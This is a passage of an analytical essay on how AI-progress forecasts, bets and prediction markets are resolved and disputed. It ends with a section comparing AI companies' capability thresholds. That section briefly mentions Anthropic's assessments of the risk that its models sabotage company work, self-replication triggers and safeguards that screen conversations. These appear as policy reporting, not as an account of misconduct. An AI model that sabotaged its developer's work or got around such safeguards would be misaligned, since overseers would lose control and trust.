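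If Brundage loses, he will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses, and if Marcus loses, he will give $2,000 to one that Brundage chooses. Brundage should accept those odds only if he thinks his chance of winning is at least 20,000/22,000, or 91%. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. Each man has also promised to donate his own stake if he wins, so charities picked by the winner will receive $22,000 either way.

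A panel of judges accepted by both men will decide the outcome, though the published terms do not name the judges. They can consult anyone and take months. They must decide whether each task is technically feasible at modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task can count as feasible even if nobody has built a system to do it.

This rule avoids the problem with Metaculus's Atari question, which stays open because no one runs the test. But the judges must instead estimate what a system could do if somebody built it. They could commission a trial, though one trial at the full allowance would cost fifty times Brundage's stake.

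Three of the tasks also depend heavily on taste, because they require Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries. The other seven tasks are not enough for Brundage to win, so AI must do at least one of these three. A major mathematical theorem would be an awkward case for the judges, because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics.

Marcus and Brundage have already revised one clause, which required AI to turn "arbitrary" proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, they narrowed it to 20 papers from different fields, all of which the AI must convert correctly, and restricted how much background material each proof could rely on. The new version is clearer but still strict, since a system that converts 98% of such papers correctly would fail the test about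 one time in three. They left the number of extra pages that a proof may require as "TBA".

### Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor's Turing test

Kurzweil and Kapor tried to settle most of these matters in advance. In 2002 they made a $20,000 bet on Kapor's prediction that no machine would pass the Turing test "by 2029". The rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) set the deadline at the end of 2029. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and the money will go to a charity of the winner's choice.

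Each man, or his nominee, sits on a three-person committee, and the two choose the third member. If they can't agree, the foundation chooses someone with a middle position. The committee then appoints three judges and three human participants whom the judges do not know. Each judge interviews the computer and each of the three people by text for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours of interviews.

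The computer must pass two tests. First, at least two of the three judges must think it is human. Second, when the judges rank the four candidates from least to most human, the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the people. Even a computer that nobody can distinguish from the people has only a 50% chance of passing the second test, or somewhat better because ties count in its favour.

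The rules require at least three trials in a session but do not specify how many the computer must pass. If it had a 50% chance of passing each trial, it would have a 7 in 8 chance of passing at least one of three, but only a 1 in 8 chance of passing all three. The committee would have to set the number, and Kurzweil's representative would have reason to want a lower one than Kapor's.

Another clause is now hard to apply. It excludes judges and human participants whose intelligence has been enhanced by a machine, including an external computer. Kurzweil and Kapor probably wanted to stop people from using AI during the test or having implants, but the literal wording might also exclude anyone who has learned something from a chatbot. They can change a rule if they find it unfair, infeasible or inconsistent with Turing's intent, and the committee can do so if either man is unavailable.

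The rules also provide for a final session in 2029, so the bet does not depend on a researcher deciding to run a suitable experiment. Kurzweil can call for an earlier session if he raises the money.

In 2014 the organisers of a Turing test announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. The Daily Dot noted that its conversations had lasted only five minutes, which was too short for the rules of Kurzweil's bet with Kapor, so Kapor owed nothing. Kurzweil agreed that the chatbot was inadequate, even though accepting it would have helped him win. He expected a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). The short chats in which GPT-4.5 fooled most judges would not meet the rules either. The bet was still open in October 2025, when forecasters on Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) expected Kurzweil to win.

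### When the judge has a stake

Kurzweil's rejection of Goostman, Caplan's A for GPT-4 and Christiano's concession over the olympiad are credible partly because each man judged against his own interests. Alexander's early claim was in his own favor, and outsiders had to correct it. We can't tell from these few cases how often bettors judge fairly, especially since people are more likely to hear about bets between well-known writers who want a reputation for honesty.

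Caplan relies on that reputation even more heavily in a bet with Holden Karnofsky, who expects AI to make the world "extremely crazy". In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agrees to pay $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Karnofsky pays $1,000. Caplan alone decides who won, but he has to pay if it is "plausible" that output reached either level. This low standard of proof partly offsets Karnofsky's disadvantage in having his opponent as the judge.

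Good faith helps less when events have made the criteria pointless. One commenter on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* thought the bet's definition of a crash had become impossible to meet, because OpenAI and Anthropic already earned more than its revenue thresholds. The bettors could agree on new thresholds, but the one who is winning under the old ones has little reason to.

A person can also look accurate by publicising only the bets that turn out well. Alexander's terms addressed this by requiring him to announce the result on his blog whoever won, but they could not correct for which disagreements he chose to bet on.

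### Ajeya Cotra scores her own predictions

Someone who publishes predictions without an opponent chooses the questions, writes the criteria and judges the results. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, did this with ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026. She made them in January and scored them early, in August, on her blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). In each of five categories, she gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do one task and about a 20% chance of being able to do a harder one.

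| Category | 80% task | Status in August | 20% task | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a short film of festival standard | Not done |
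| Designing games | Make a basic two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent, much longer game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

The olympiad prediction was easy to settle, because AI systems had solved every problem and nobody had to decide which was hardest. The prediction about a journal paper was much less clear. Cotra had predicted that AI would probably still be unable to "write a paper that could get published" from scratch in a leading journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August, AI agents had found software-verified proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions. Cotra decided that her prediction was clearly wrong.

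When Cotra announced this on X, several people objected that AI agents could not explain their research well enough to write the paper by themselves. A proof checker can confirm that each step is valid, but journals also expect authors to explain why a result matters and how the argument works. Cotra agreed that this made the outcome ambiguous, and thought AI might still write too poorly at the end of the year to meet the prediction's wording. But in January she had mainly been thinking about the mathematics, so she judged the prediction "beaten in spirit".

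Cotra's critics read her prediction more accurately, since its text requires AI to write a paper. Her account of what she meant is also believable, because she had listed the task under mathematics, alongside an olympiad problem. Two separate predictions would have recorded both whether AI could prove a publishable result and whether it could write up that result unaided. It would still be hard to judge whether a paper "could get published" without submitting it to a journal.

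The choice greatly affects Cotra's score. With a forecast of 20%, the Brier penalty is 0.04 if the event does not happen and 0.64 if it does. Across ten predictions, the ruling changes her average by 0.06, compared with the 0.16 average a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect. Counting the paper as a success makes her look less accurate but supports her warning that AI is advancing faster than expected, so she has some interest in either ruling.

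The birthday party was hard to score for a different reason. The AI would have to find a date, send invitations, keep track of replies, and order food and decorations within a budget. Cotra thought AI seemed to have every necessary skill, but she knew of no public example of it doing the whole job. She used two AI models, Fable and Sol, to help with scoring. Fable's assessment was that an AI had probably done it without anyone documenting it, while Sol's was that no AI probably had. Cotra leaned towards Sol's view but called the outcome unclear, because an AI might manage the party only with more preparation and expense than a parent would accept.

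In January, Cotra had written in Planned Obsolescence that for tasks that would be expensive to test, she would rely on the best judgment of friends who understood current AI, and would allow the AI a budget similar to what a person would charge. The budget rule helps with the birthday party, but somebody still has to run the test. For the wedding, Cotra treated the lack of an example as strong evidence that AI could not do it, because people would pay for such a service and she was confident she would have heard about the first one. A successful birthday party could much more easily go unnoticed.

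One prediction also changed between the two posts. In January, it required AI to match a top player at Slay the Spire 2, a strategy card game. In August, Cotra scored it against a top player who had been playing for 50 hours, which is an easier standard. AI fell short of both standards, so the change didn't affect the result, but it shows why people who score their own predictions should copy the original wording before they look at the results.

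Cotra estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but she was wary of applying this to larger questions, such as when AI will automate AI research. She had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and she noted that this "also makes them disproportionately easier for AI systems". This is probably because developers can train a model on many attempts at a task when it is easy to check which ones succeeded. Her results fit this explanation, since AI was well ahead of her predictions in mathematics and roughly on schedule in logistics. Even a fair judge could therefore overestimate AI's general progress by scoring only tasks that make good forecasting questions.

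## How often questions fail, and who settles disputes

Platforms that run thousands of forecasting questions could show how often questions fail, which a handful of bets between well-known writers can't. But the platforms publish few figures, and those are easy to misread.

In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with deadlines between six months and more than six years away. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, counted 69 of the 111 questions as unambiguously resolved by June 2023. The count does not separate the other 42 into those that had failed and those that were not yet due. At most 38% had failed by then, but this limit is too loose to be very useful.

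Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions across all subjects, according to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), a study by the forecasting company FutureSearch. This is the closest thing to a general failure rate. No one seems to have published a rate for AI questions alone. That rate could well be higher, because many AI questions run for years and depend on tests that close or change.

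### Questions written and settled by AI

FutureSearch wanted a large supply of questions for testing AI forecasters, so it had AI agents write them. The agents started from 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, and proposed up to seven rough questions for each. Other agents searched the web and added exact resolution criteria. Without web research, the models tended to invent resolution sources or to ask, for example, whether a space mission would fly by a certain date even though its operator had already postponed it.

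Other agents then checked each question for quality, ambiguity and whether an AI could resolve it. A question had to get the top mark on all three. Of 14,073 candidates, 1,499 remained after these checks and the removal of duplicates. All 1,499 were due to resolve between mid-October and the end of December 2025.

Three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolved the questions in January 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was used when their answers differed. To check the results, an expert forecaster carefully resolved 100 questions chosen at random. The AI system had made four mistakes on these. It gave one wrong Yes and one wrong No, and it answered two questions that it should have annulled.

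The expert thought three of the 100 questions should be annulled because the permitted sources did not have the data. For one question, a US government shutdown had stopped an agency from collecting it, and for the other two, the sources had never published it. Allowing for the small sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of their questions were flawed and that their resolver was wrong 4.9% of the time.

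They conclude that their questions are at least as good as those people write for Metaculus, but the evidence can't support that claim. The plausible range for their flaw rate is 1.1% to 8.4%, which includes Metaculus' 8%. Their questions also had to last only three months, and a benchmark is much less likely to close in that time than in five years. None of the twelve subject groups was about AI.

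The resolver annulled only 5 of the 1,499 questions as flawed, or 0.3%, about a tenth of the rate the expert's sample implies. Gemini alone would have annulled none, because it tended to accept search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. For example, one question asked whether a US government page would list certain grants between two dates. Gemini looked at the current page, saw a recent "last updated" date and gave an answer. Opus 4.5 either recognised that it couldn't verify the answer or found archived copies of the page from the right period. A low annulment rate can therefore result from poor checking as well as from good questions.

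Even with AI assistance, the expert took an average of 13 minutes to check each question carefully, and as long as 55 minutes for some. The average is close to Metaculus' limit of about 15 minutes.

### How missing questions change who looks accurate

Annulments can distort the record of AI progress, as the earlier formula showed, and can also change which forecaster scores better. Suppose Ana and Ben each answer ten questions about whether AI will reach certain test scores. Ana says 90% every time and Ben says 60%. AI reaches eight of the ten scores, but the leaderboards for four of those eight tests have closed, so the platform annuls those four questions. It scores the other six, of which four resolve Yes and two resolve No.

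| Average Brier penalty (lower is better) | If all ten counted | On the six scored questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, who said 90% | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Ben, who said 60% | 0.20 | 0.23 |

Ana was the better forecaster, but the record shows Ben ahead.

Annulments can also change what a whole tournament seems to show. Prieto found no overall bias in the resolved questions of the Metaculus tournament, but only because opposite errors cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of AI papers. If benchmark questions had been annulled more often than the rest, the same forecasters would have looked too optimistic about AI. Prieto also doubted that some of the other questions had much to do with AI. One set was about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the best lack the graphics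 chips used to train AI.

### Polymarket's bonds and votes

When a market fails, someone has to decide who gets the money. Polymarket uses a system called UMA. Polymarket describes the steps as follows:

1. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the proposal by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the market settles.
3. A dispute leads to a second proposal, which anyone can dispute in the same way.
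4. If somebody does, the two sides present evidence on the chat service Discord for 24 to 48 hours.
5. Holders of the UMA cryptocurrency then vote for about 48 hours, with one vote per token.

The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* describes a change that restricts proposals to an approved list, which began with 37 addresses, although the documentation says anyone can make a proposal. Anyone can still dispute proposals.

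If a case goes to a vote, the winning side gets its bond back plus half of the loser's. A disputer therefore stands to gain $375 or lose $750, and should go ahead only with at least a two-thirds chance of winning. This discourages frivolous disputes by people with no other stake. But suppose a trader holds 20,000 tokens that will pay $1 each if the dispute succeeds and nothing if it fails. Winning is now worth $20,375, so disputing makes sense whenever the chance of success is above

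750 / (750 + 20,375) ≈ 3.6%

In a large market, then, the bond does little to stop the losing side from trying its luck.

Voters face a penalty too, because those in the minority lose some of their tokens to the majority. *Mantic Monday* compares this to a beauty contest in which the judges win by picking the most popular contestant. The hope is that voters will expect one another to choose the truth, since that is the easiest answer to coordinate on. Token holders also have a longer-term reason to vote honestly, because their tokens lose value if people stop trusting the system.

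This works well when the truth is obvious. When the wording is ambiguous, voters have to look for other signs of how the majority will vote. *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026) describes a $12 million market on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. Trump told reporters he had spoken to Xi about the war in Iran, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. On March 29, with no fresh news of a conversation, the price of Yes climbed to 96.5 cents after a voter with about 10% of the voting power announced a Yes vote on Discord.

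Polymarket then published a clarification that there was no consensus of credible reporting that the two men had spoken. Dozens of voters switched sides, and the market resolved No. Polymarket's rules allow such clarifications as long as they don't change the question's fundamental intent. Token holders still officially decide, but each can infer from a company statement how the others are likely to vote.

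The worst failure that *Mantic Monday* describes involved the same mechanism. In February 2025, voters decided that an apparent minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States did not count as a full agreement, and the deal soon collapsed. In March, traders who held Yes tried again, waiting until Polymarket's staff were out of the office and few people were voting to argue that the February agreement had counted. Two minutes before voting closed, a Polymarket employee recommended No. It was too late for voters to change their minds, so Polymarket switched its recommendation to Yes, and Yes won with 99% of the vote. A near-unanimous vote can therefore be poor evidence that voters found the answer clear.

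### Judges with money on the outcome

In May 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* investigated who these voters are. *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026) describes the case of Garrick Wilhelm, a Canadian who bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah would not reach a ceasefire. Israel reached a truce with the Lebanese government, and traders argued over whether this counted as a deal with Hezbollah. Wilhelm thought the rules supported his position, but anonymous token holders decided the dispute, and he lost.

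Those token holders can bet on the markets they judge. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarises the *Journal*'s analysis of blockchain records, which found that at least 60% of active UMA voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts. In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had money on the outcome, and in most disputes the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power.

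Devor, writing for *Barron's*, found a much higher share. In a random sample of 50 votes over four months, 36 included voters with active bets on the market in question. If the true share were one in five, only about ten would have, so chance cannot explain the gap. The two newspapers probably matched voters to accounts differently, and they covered different periods.

In all 36 cases, the voters voted the way they had bet. Honest voters would do this too, since a trader who sincerely thinks the answer is Yes will both buy Yes and vote for it. Better evidence of bias would be voters who interpreted similar wording differently when their bets changed, or outcomes that would have been different without the votes of people who had bet. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Devor that those votes had not changed any result.

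Polymarket replied that voters who get the answer wrong lose tokens, whatever bets they hold. But the penalty falls on voters in the minority, who are not necessarily wrong. It gives little protection against voters with a stake in the outcome if they expect to win the vote, especially when ten wallets hold most of the votes.

One prominent voter, known as Scout, admitted to regularly voting on markets in which he held positions. He told the *Journal* that the only alternatives were "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest". His description is self-serving, but the problem is real, because reading the rules and evidence for an obscure market takes time, and people with money at stake are the most likely to make the effort. A paid panel whose members hold no bets would be another solution, but it would cost money.

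### Kalshi decides for itself

Kalshi avoids the voting problem by having its own staff settle disputes. A spokesperson told Devor that the company tries to prevent disputes by writing contracts that provide for every possible event.

Unexpected events can still leave a question's outcome in dispute. In February 2026, traders on Polymarket and Kalshi had bet on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform at the Super Bowl. She danced onstage. According to Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026), Polymarket counted this as a performance, while Kalshi declined to decide and "essentially gave out refunds". *It's Not on the House*, by the law firm Steptoe, suggests that these were not strictly refunds. In its account, a holder of $20 worth of No contracts gets $14.80 back, or 74 cents a contract, whatever the contracts originally cost. Someone who had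 paid 90 cents a contract therefore lost money, and someone who had paid 50 cents made a profit.

A trader who had bet on Yes complained to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator that oversees Kalshi, and asked for about $3,700. The regulator distanced itself from the dispute, saying that such markets operate under their own rulebooks. Kalshi's customers can at least identify who made the decision, but they may have little chance of changing it.

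Staff can also stick too closely to the wording. Kalshi ran a market on how many people watched the 2025 Oscars, to be settled when a major news source published the figure. The *New York Times* published a number within minutes of the ceremony, without calling it preliminary, and a higher, correct one the next day. *Mantic Monday* recounts that Kalshi paid out on the first number. This met the criteria, but traders who had predicted the real audience lost.

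### AI models as arbiters

A cheap, neutral arbiter would solve several of these problems, so researchers have tested whether AI models could do the job. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) collected records of 140,582 Polymarket events up to October 2025 and found that 558 had been disputed. Those 558 had attracted $972 million in trading.

Researchers asked five models to search the web and apply the rules to the 259 disputed markets that had reached a final resolution. Each model answered three times, and its majority answer counted. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA's outcome in 89.6% of cases, and Qwen Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were close behind. An OpenAI search model agreed least often, at 71.4%.

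These numbers measure agreement with UMA, so a model that copied UMA's mistakes would score higher than one that corrected them. One of the best-known disputes was over whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit before July 2025, in a market with over $200 million in trading. He wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit. Some media called the outfit a suit, but the token holders eventually decided on No. A model that answered Yes would have been marked wrong, even though a menswear expert thought the outfit met the technical definition of a suit.

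The researchers told the models to use only information from before each vote, but a model might not have followed the instruction, or its training data might have included the result. It would also help to know how many of the 259 markets resolved No, because if most did, a program that always answered No would agree with UMA much of the time.

The models were much worse at predicting disputes. Given only the rules and dates of 1,098 markets, half of which had led to disputes, the best model classified 57% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that disputes come mostly from messy events, such as conflicting news reports, rather than from unclear writing. The suit market only partly fits that explanation, since clearer wording could have defined a suit. The models may simply be bad, as people are, at imagining which events will expose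 a gap in the rules.

This is also a reason for caution about the results from FutureSearch, whose agents used AI to reject ambiguous questions before anyone forecast on them. About 96% of the remaining questions were sound, but the study did not establish how much the ambiguity check contributed. Questions about scheduled publications and official decisions over three months would probably have a low failure rate even without the check.

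### Four winners on one AI leaderboard

The disputes that made the news were about wars, politicians and celebrities. AI markets on Polymarket have attracted less controversy, perhaps because many of them need little interpretation. In the most popular type, traders bet on which company has the best AI model, and the market is settled using Arena, a website where people vote for the answer they prefer from two anonymous models.

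The August 2025 market attracted $7.5 million in trading. Under the rules in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*, the winner would be the company with the highest score on the "Leaderboard" tab at noon Eastern time on August 31, with "style control" off. Style control adjusts the scores for features such as length and formatting, because voters tend to like long, neatly formatted answers whether or not they are better. If two companies tied, the first alphabetically would win, so Google would beat xAI.

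The next month's market, described in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September?*, used the same website with style control on, and Google won. By June 2026, Polymarket was running both versions at once. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* records about $5 million in trading with style control off, and Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has top AI model end of June?* records about $1 million with it on. The 2026 rules also break ties differently, first by a model's rank, then by its score including any hidden decimals, and only then by alphabetical order.

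A Kalshi contract on the same leaderboard pays if a company has the top-ranked model on any day before the deadline, whereas Polymarket's markets settle only on the ranking at the time of the check.

A hypothetical month shows how much these details matter. OpenAI leads for two days, then loses the top spot. At noon on the last day, with style control off, Google scores 1,500.1 and xAI scores 1,500.4, but the website displays both scores as 1,500. With style control on, Anthropic leads.

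| Rules | Who wins |
|---|---|
| Polymarket 2025, style control off | Google, on the alphabet, if "tied" refers to the displayed score |
| Polymarket 2026, style control off | xAI, on the hidden decimals |
| Polymarket 2026, style control on | Anthropic |
| Kalshi, any day before the deadline | OpenAI, along with anyone else who led for a day |

Each answer is easy to verify without a vote. But a reader who saw only that a company had won the market for "best AI model" would not know which of these things had happened.

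In Polymarket Explorer's *Best AI model on June 20?*, a market on individual models, any model not listed when the market opened counts as "Other". If a company released the best model a week later, everyone who had bet on its older models would lose. If two versions of a model are still tied after the decimals in their scores are compared, the one with the shorter name wins, so "claude-opus-4-6" beats "claude-opus-4-6-thinking".

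People can easily lose sight of a market's rules. Only the Arena ranking counted in Polymarket's *Best AI model on August 31*, but the commentary on that market discusses scores on difficult benchmarks, prices, tool use and safety as factors that could decide the outcome. Most of these affect the ranking indirectly at best.

### Changing the source instead of the forecast

A precise source makes a question easier to settle, but it also gives cheats a clear target. The false map that settled the Myrnohrad market is the clearest example. The market's price had fallen towards zero because Russia was obviously not about to take the town, so anyone who knew about the coming edit to the map could buy Yes for almost nothing. The Institute for the Study of War later fired a staff member who had presumably been involved. The exact profit isn't publicly known, but *Mantic Monday* guesses that the cheat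 made several hundred thousand dollars.

A rule allowing time for corrections, or requiring a second source, might have prevented the wrong result. But waiting for corrections delays payment, and two sources can disagree.

Traders can also manipulate what a source measures without tampering with the source itself. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) reports on a study of about 16,000 five-minute Polymarket contracts that settled on the price of bitcoin. The researchers repeatedly found bursts of buying or selling on the Binance exchange in the last few seconds. They estimated that this moved about $1.28 million from ordinary traders to more sophisticated ones over two months, or about $80 per contract. The price feed was accurate each time, but the contracts were vulnerable because their settlement rule gave so much weight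 to the price at one instant.

The Arena markets similarly depend on a leaderboard at noon on one day. There is no evidence here that anyone has manipulated Arena to win a bet, and moving a ranking built from many people's votes should be harder than moving a price for a few seconds. But companies choose when to release their models, and an employee who knows the date has an advantage over other traders.

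### Few failures, but out of how many?

Scott Alexander thinks critics of prediction markets make too much of such stories. In *Mantic Monday* he estimates that Polymarket resolves about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi about five thousand, so a few are bound to go wrong. Of the disputed cases he reviews, he considers only the Ukrainian minerals deal a real breakdown of the voting system. He calls the others, including the suit and Venezuela, "honest cases of ambiguous rules". He adds that Polymarket's staff already spend much of their time trying to clarify rules, but that nobody can write rules in advance for everything that might happen.

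Polymarket's figures seem to support him. The company told Devor that only 0.21% of its markets had gone to a UMA vote in the previous twelve months. But the number of disputes has grown quickly. Chepkova reports more than 1,150 by mid-May 2026, already more than in all of 2025. The newsletter Market Briefs puts the past year's total at close to 2,000 contracts, with roughly $5 billion at stake.

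If 2,000 disputes are 0.21% of the total, Polymarket ran nearly a million markets in a year, about eighty times Alexander's estimate of 12,000. The two totals probably include different kinds of markets. Five-minute bitcoin contracts alone would add about 100,000 a year, and a computer can settle them from a price feed. Including them makes the failure rate look tiny but doesn't show how often questions that need judgment go wrong. With Alexander's total, the rate would be one in six. That is surely too high, since the 2,000 disputes and his 12,000 markets don't cover the same set, but it shows how much the rate depends on which markets are counted.

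The number of disputes is also an imperfect measure of how many questions fail. Some disputes come from losing traders with a weak case, as expected from the arithmetic of the bond. But a badly written market with $200 bet on it may settle wrongly because nobody will risk $750 to object. A market can also settle without a dispute on a condition that most readers missed, such as the open-source requirement in Polymarket's olympiad market.

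Alexander is probably right that most disputes reflect honest ambiguity, and that outright corruption is rare among thousands of markets. His argument is less reassuring for someone who relies on one particular question, because the average across markets includes easily settled questions about sports results and bitcoin prices. A question about whether an AI can do a certain job is more like the one about the suit.

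## Capability thresholds that AI companies judge for themselves

An AI company with a safety policy decides which capabilities are dangerous enough to call for action, tests its own models for them, judges whether they have reached a threshold, and can amend the policy at any time. By contrast, the token holders who settle Polymarket's disputes cannot rewrite the question, though they may have money on the outcome.

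Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. If AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI, other dangerous capabilities could arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them.

### Three versions of one threshold

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025).

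| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | None | "High": the model helps each researcher as much as "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past |
| Upper threshold | AI could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or "we observe or expect" AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automation | "Critical": a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
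| Who decides | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group | Google's internal governance bodies |
| Main evidence | Benchmark trends, other internal data and staff surveys | Automated tests, then closer study | Tests meant to give early warning |
| What follows | More security, monitoring and outside review | More security at High, and at Critical a halt to development until the company has specified safeguards | More security, and a safety review before wide internal use |

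The same facts could meet some of these thresholds but not others. Suppose AI has doubled the speed of a company's progress and each researcher works several times faster, but people still direct the research. That would probably meet Anthropic's threshold, OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's lower one. It would fall well short of OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires roughly a fivefold speed-up, and of Google DeepMind's upper one.

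Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, an employee, oversees the company's scaling policy and decides how to interpret it. The officer and the chief executive propose amendments. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group that has no financial stake in Anthropic and elects some of its directors.

### From fixed tests to a general case

In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic planned to apply stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and keep itself running without human help. In October 2024 it changed this trigger to a checkpoint that required only more testing and faster preparation. It explained that it had chosen the original level while still working out what the threats were, and that a model at that level would not need the stronger safeguards.

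Anthropic also stopped specifying tests in advance. Instead, it had to make a case that each model was far enough from every threshold. It argued that a fixed test could miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

Anthropic admitted breaking some of its rules in their first year. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some of its tests had left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as having it reason step by step. Anthropic thought the added risk was minimal and that the three extra days had made the tests better. Both claims are plausible, but Anthropic also doubled the interval between tests to six months, which it could do because it sets its own rules.

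The October 2024 version added a threshold for AI research, which Anthropic split in two in March 2025. A model would cross the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate progress.

### Claude Opus 4 and the rule for uncertain cases

An AI company can't annul a doubtful case as a forecasting platform can, so its policy needs a rule for uncertain cases. Under the May 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model with ordinary safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. If it was unsure, it had to strengthen the safeguards or withhold the model, even without proof of danger.

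That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, which it had done for every earlier model. It applied the stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, which include programs that screen conversations for dangerous content and better protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic described the step as precautionary and provisional.

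This rule reduces missed triggers but produces more false ones. Anthropic applied safeguards to Opus 4 without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous, so they were already in place if it was. If it was harmless, Anthropic spent money on security it didn't need, and some biologists probably had innocent questions blocked.

Anthropic still decided what the precaution required. Eight days before the release, it had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal the model. It reasoned that large numbers of people were more likely to get help with weapons through a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than through theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. The argument is sensible, but outsiders had no say in the change.

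### A threshold removed as models came near it

By early 2026, Anthropic was having the same difficulty with its AI R&D-4 threshold. On February 10, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". As a precaution, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, a step close to what its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

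Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the whole document. The current policy has no threshold for automating entry-level research. To meet its threshold for research automation, AI must be able to replace the entire research staff or double the speed of progress, both of which are harder than automating entry-level work.

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was competition. The old policy committed it to making its own models acceptably safe whatever other companies did. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose the ability to do useful safety research. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It had also found fixed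 lists of controls too rigid for models that don't yet exist.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research group GovAI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but on balance it preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving its author's views rather than Anthropic's, predicted that some people would be upset to see "hard commitments" go, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise them.

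The argument about competitors explains why Anthropic would no longer promise to pause, but not why it had to raise the threshold for AI research. A company can admit that it has crossed a threshold without promising to pause. Some of Anthropic's duties did become broader. It must now publish a risk report every three to six months, and must discuss sabotage in each one whether or not AI can automate any job.

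METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, was the outside reviewer for the first of these reports, from February 2026. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). The report relied partly on a survey of staff about their use of AI, which was too small and too coarsely worded to reveal much about risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that much of the other evidence was not public. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it.

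### What has to double

In version 3.0, Anthropic described the acceleration that worried it as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either doubling the progress of AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity. In April 2026 Anthropic chose the first meaning.

The two are very different. In the policy's own example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years give 9 × 9, or an 81-fold gain, and progress has doubled if that happens in one year. If computing power still only triples, the algorithms must improve by

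81 / 3 = 27 = 3³

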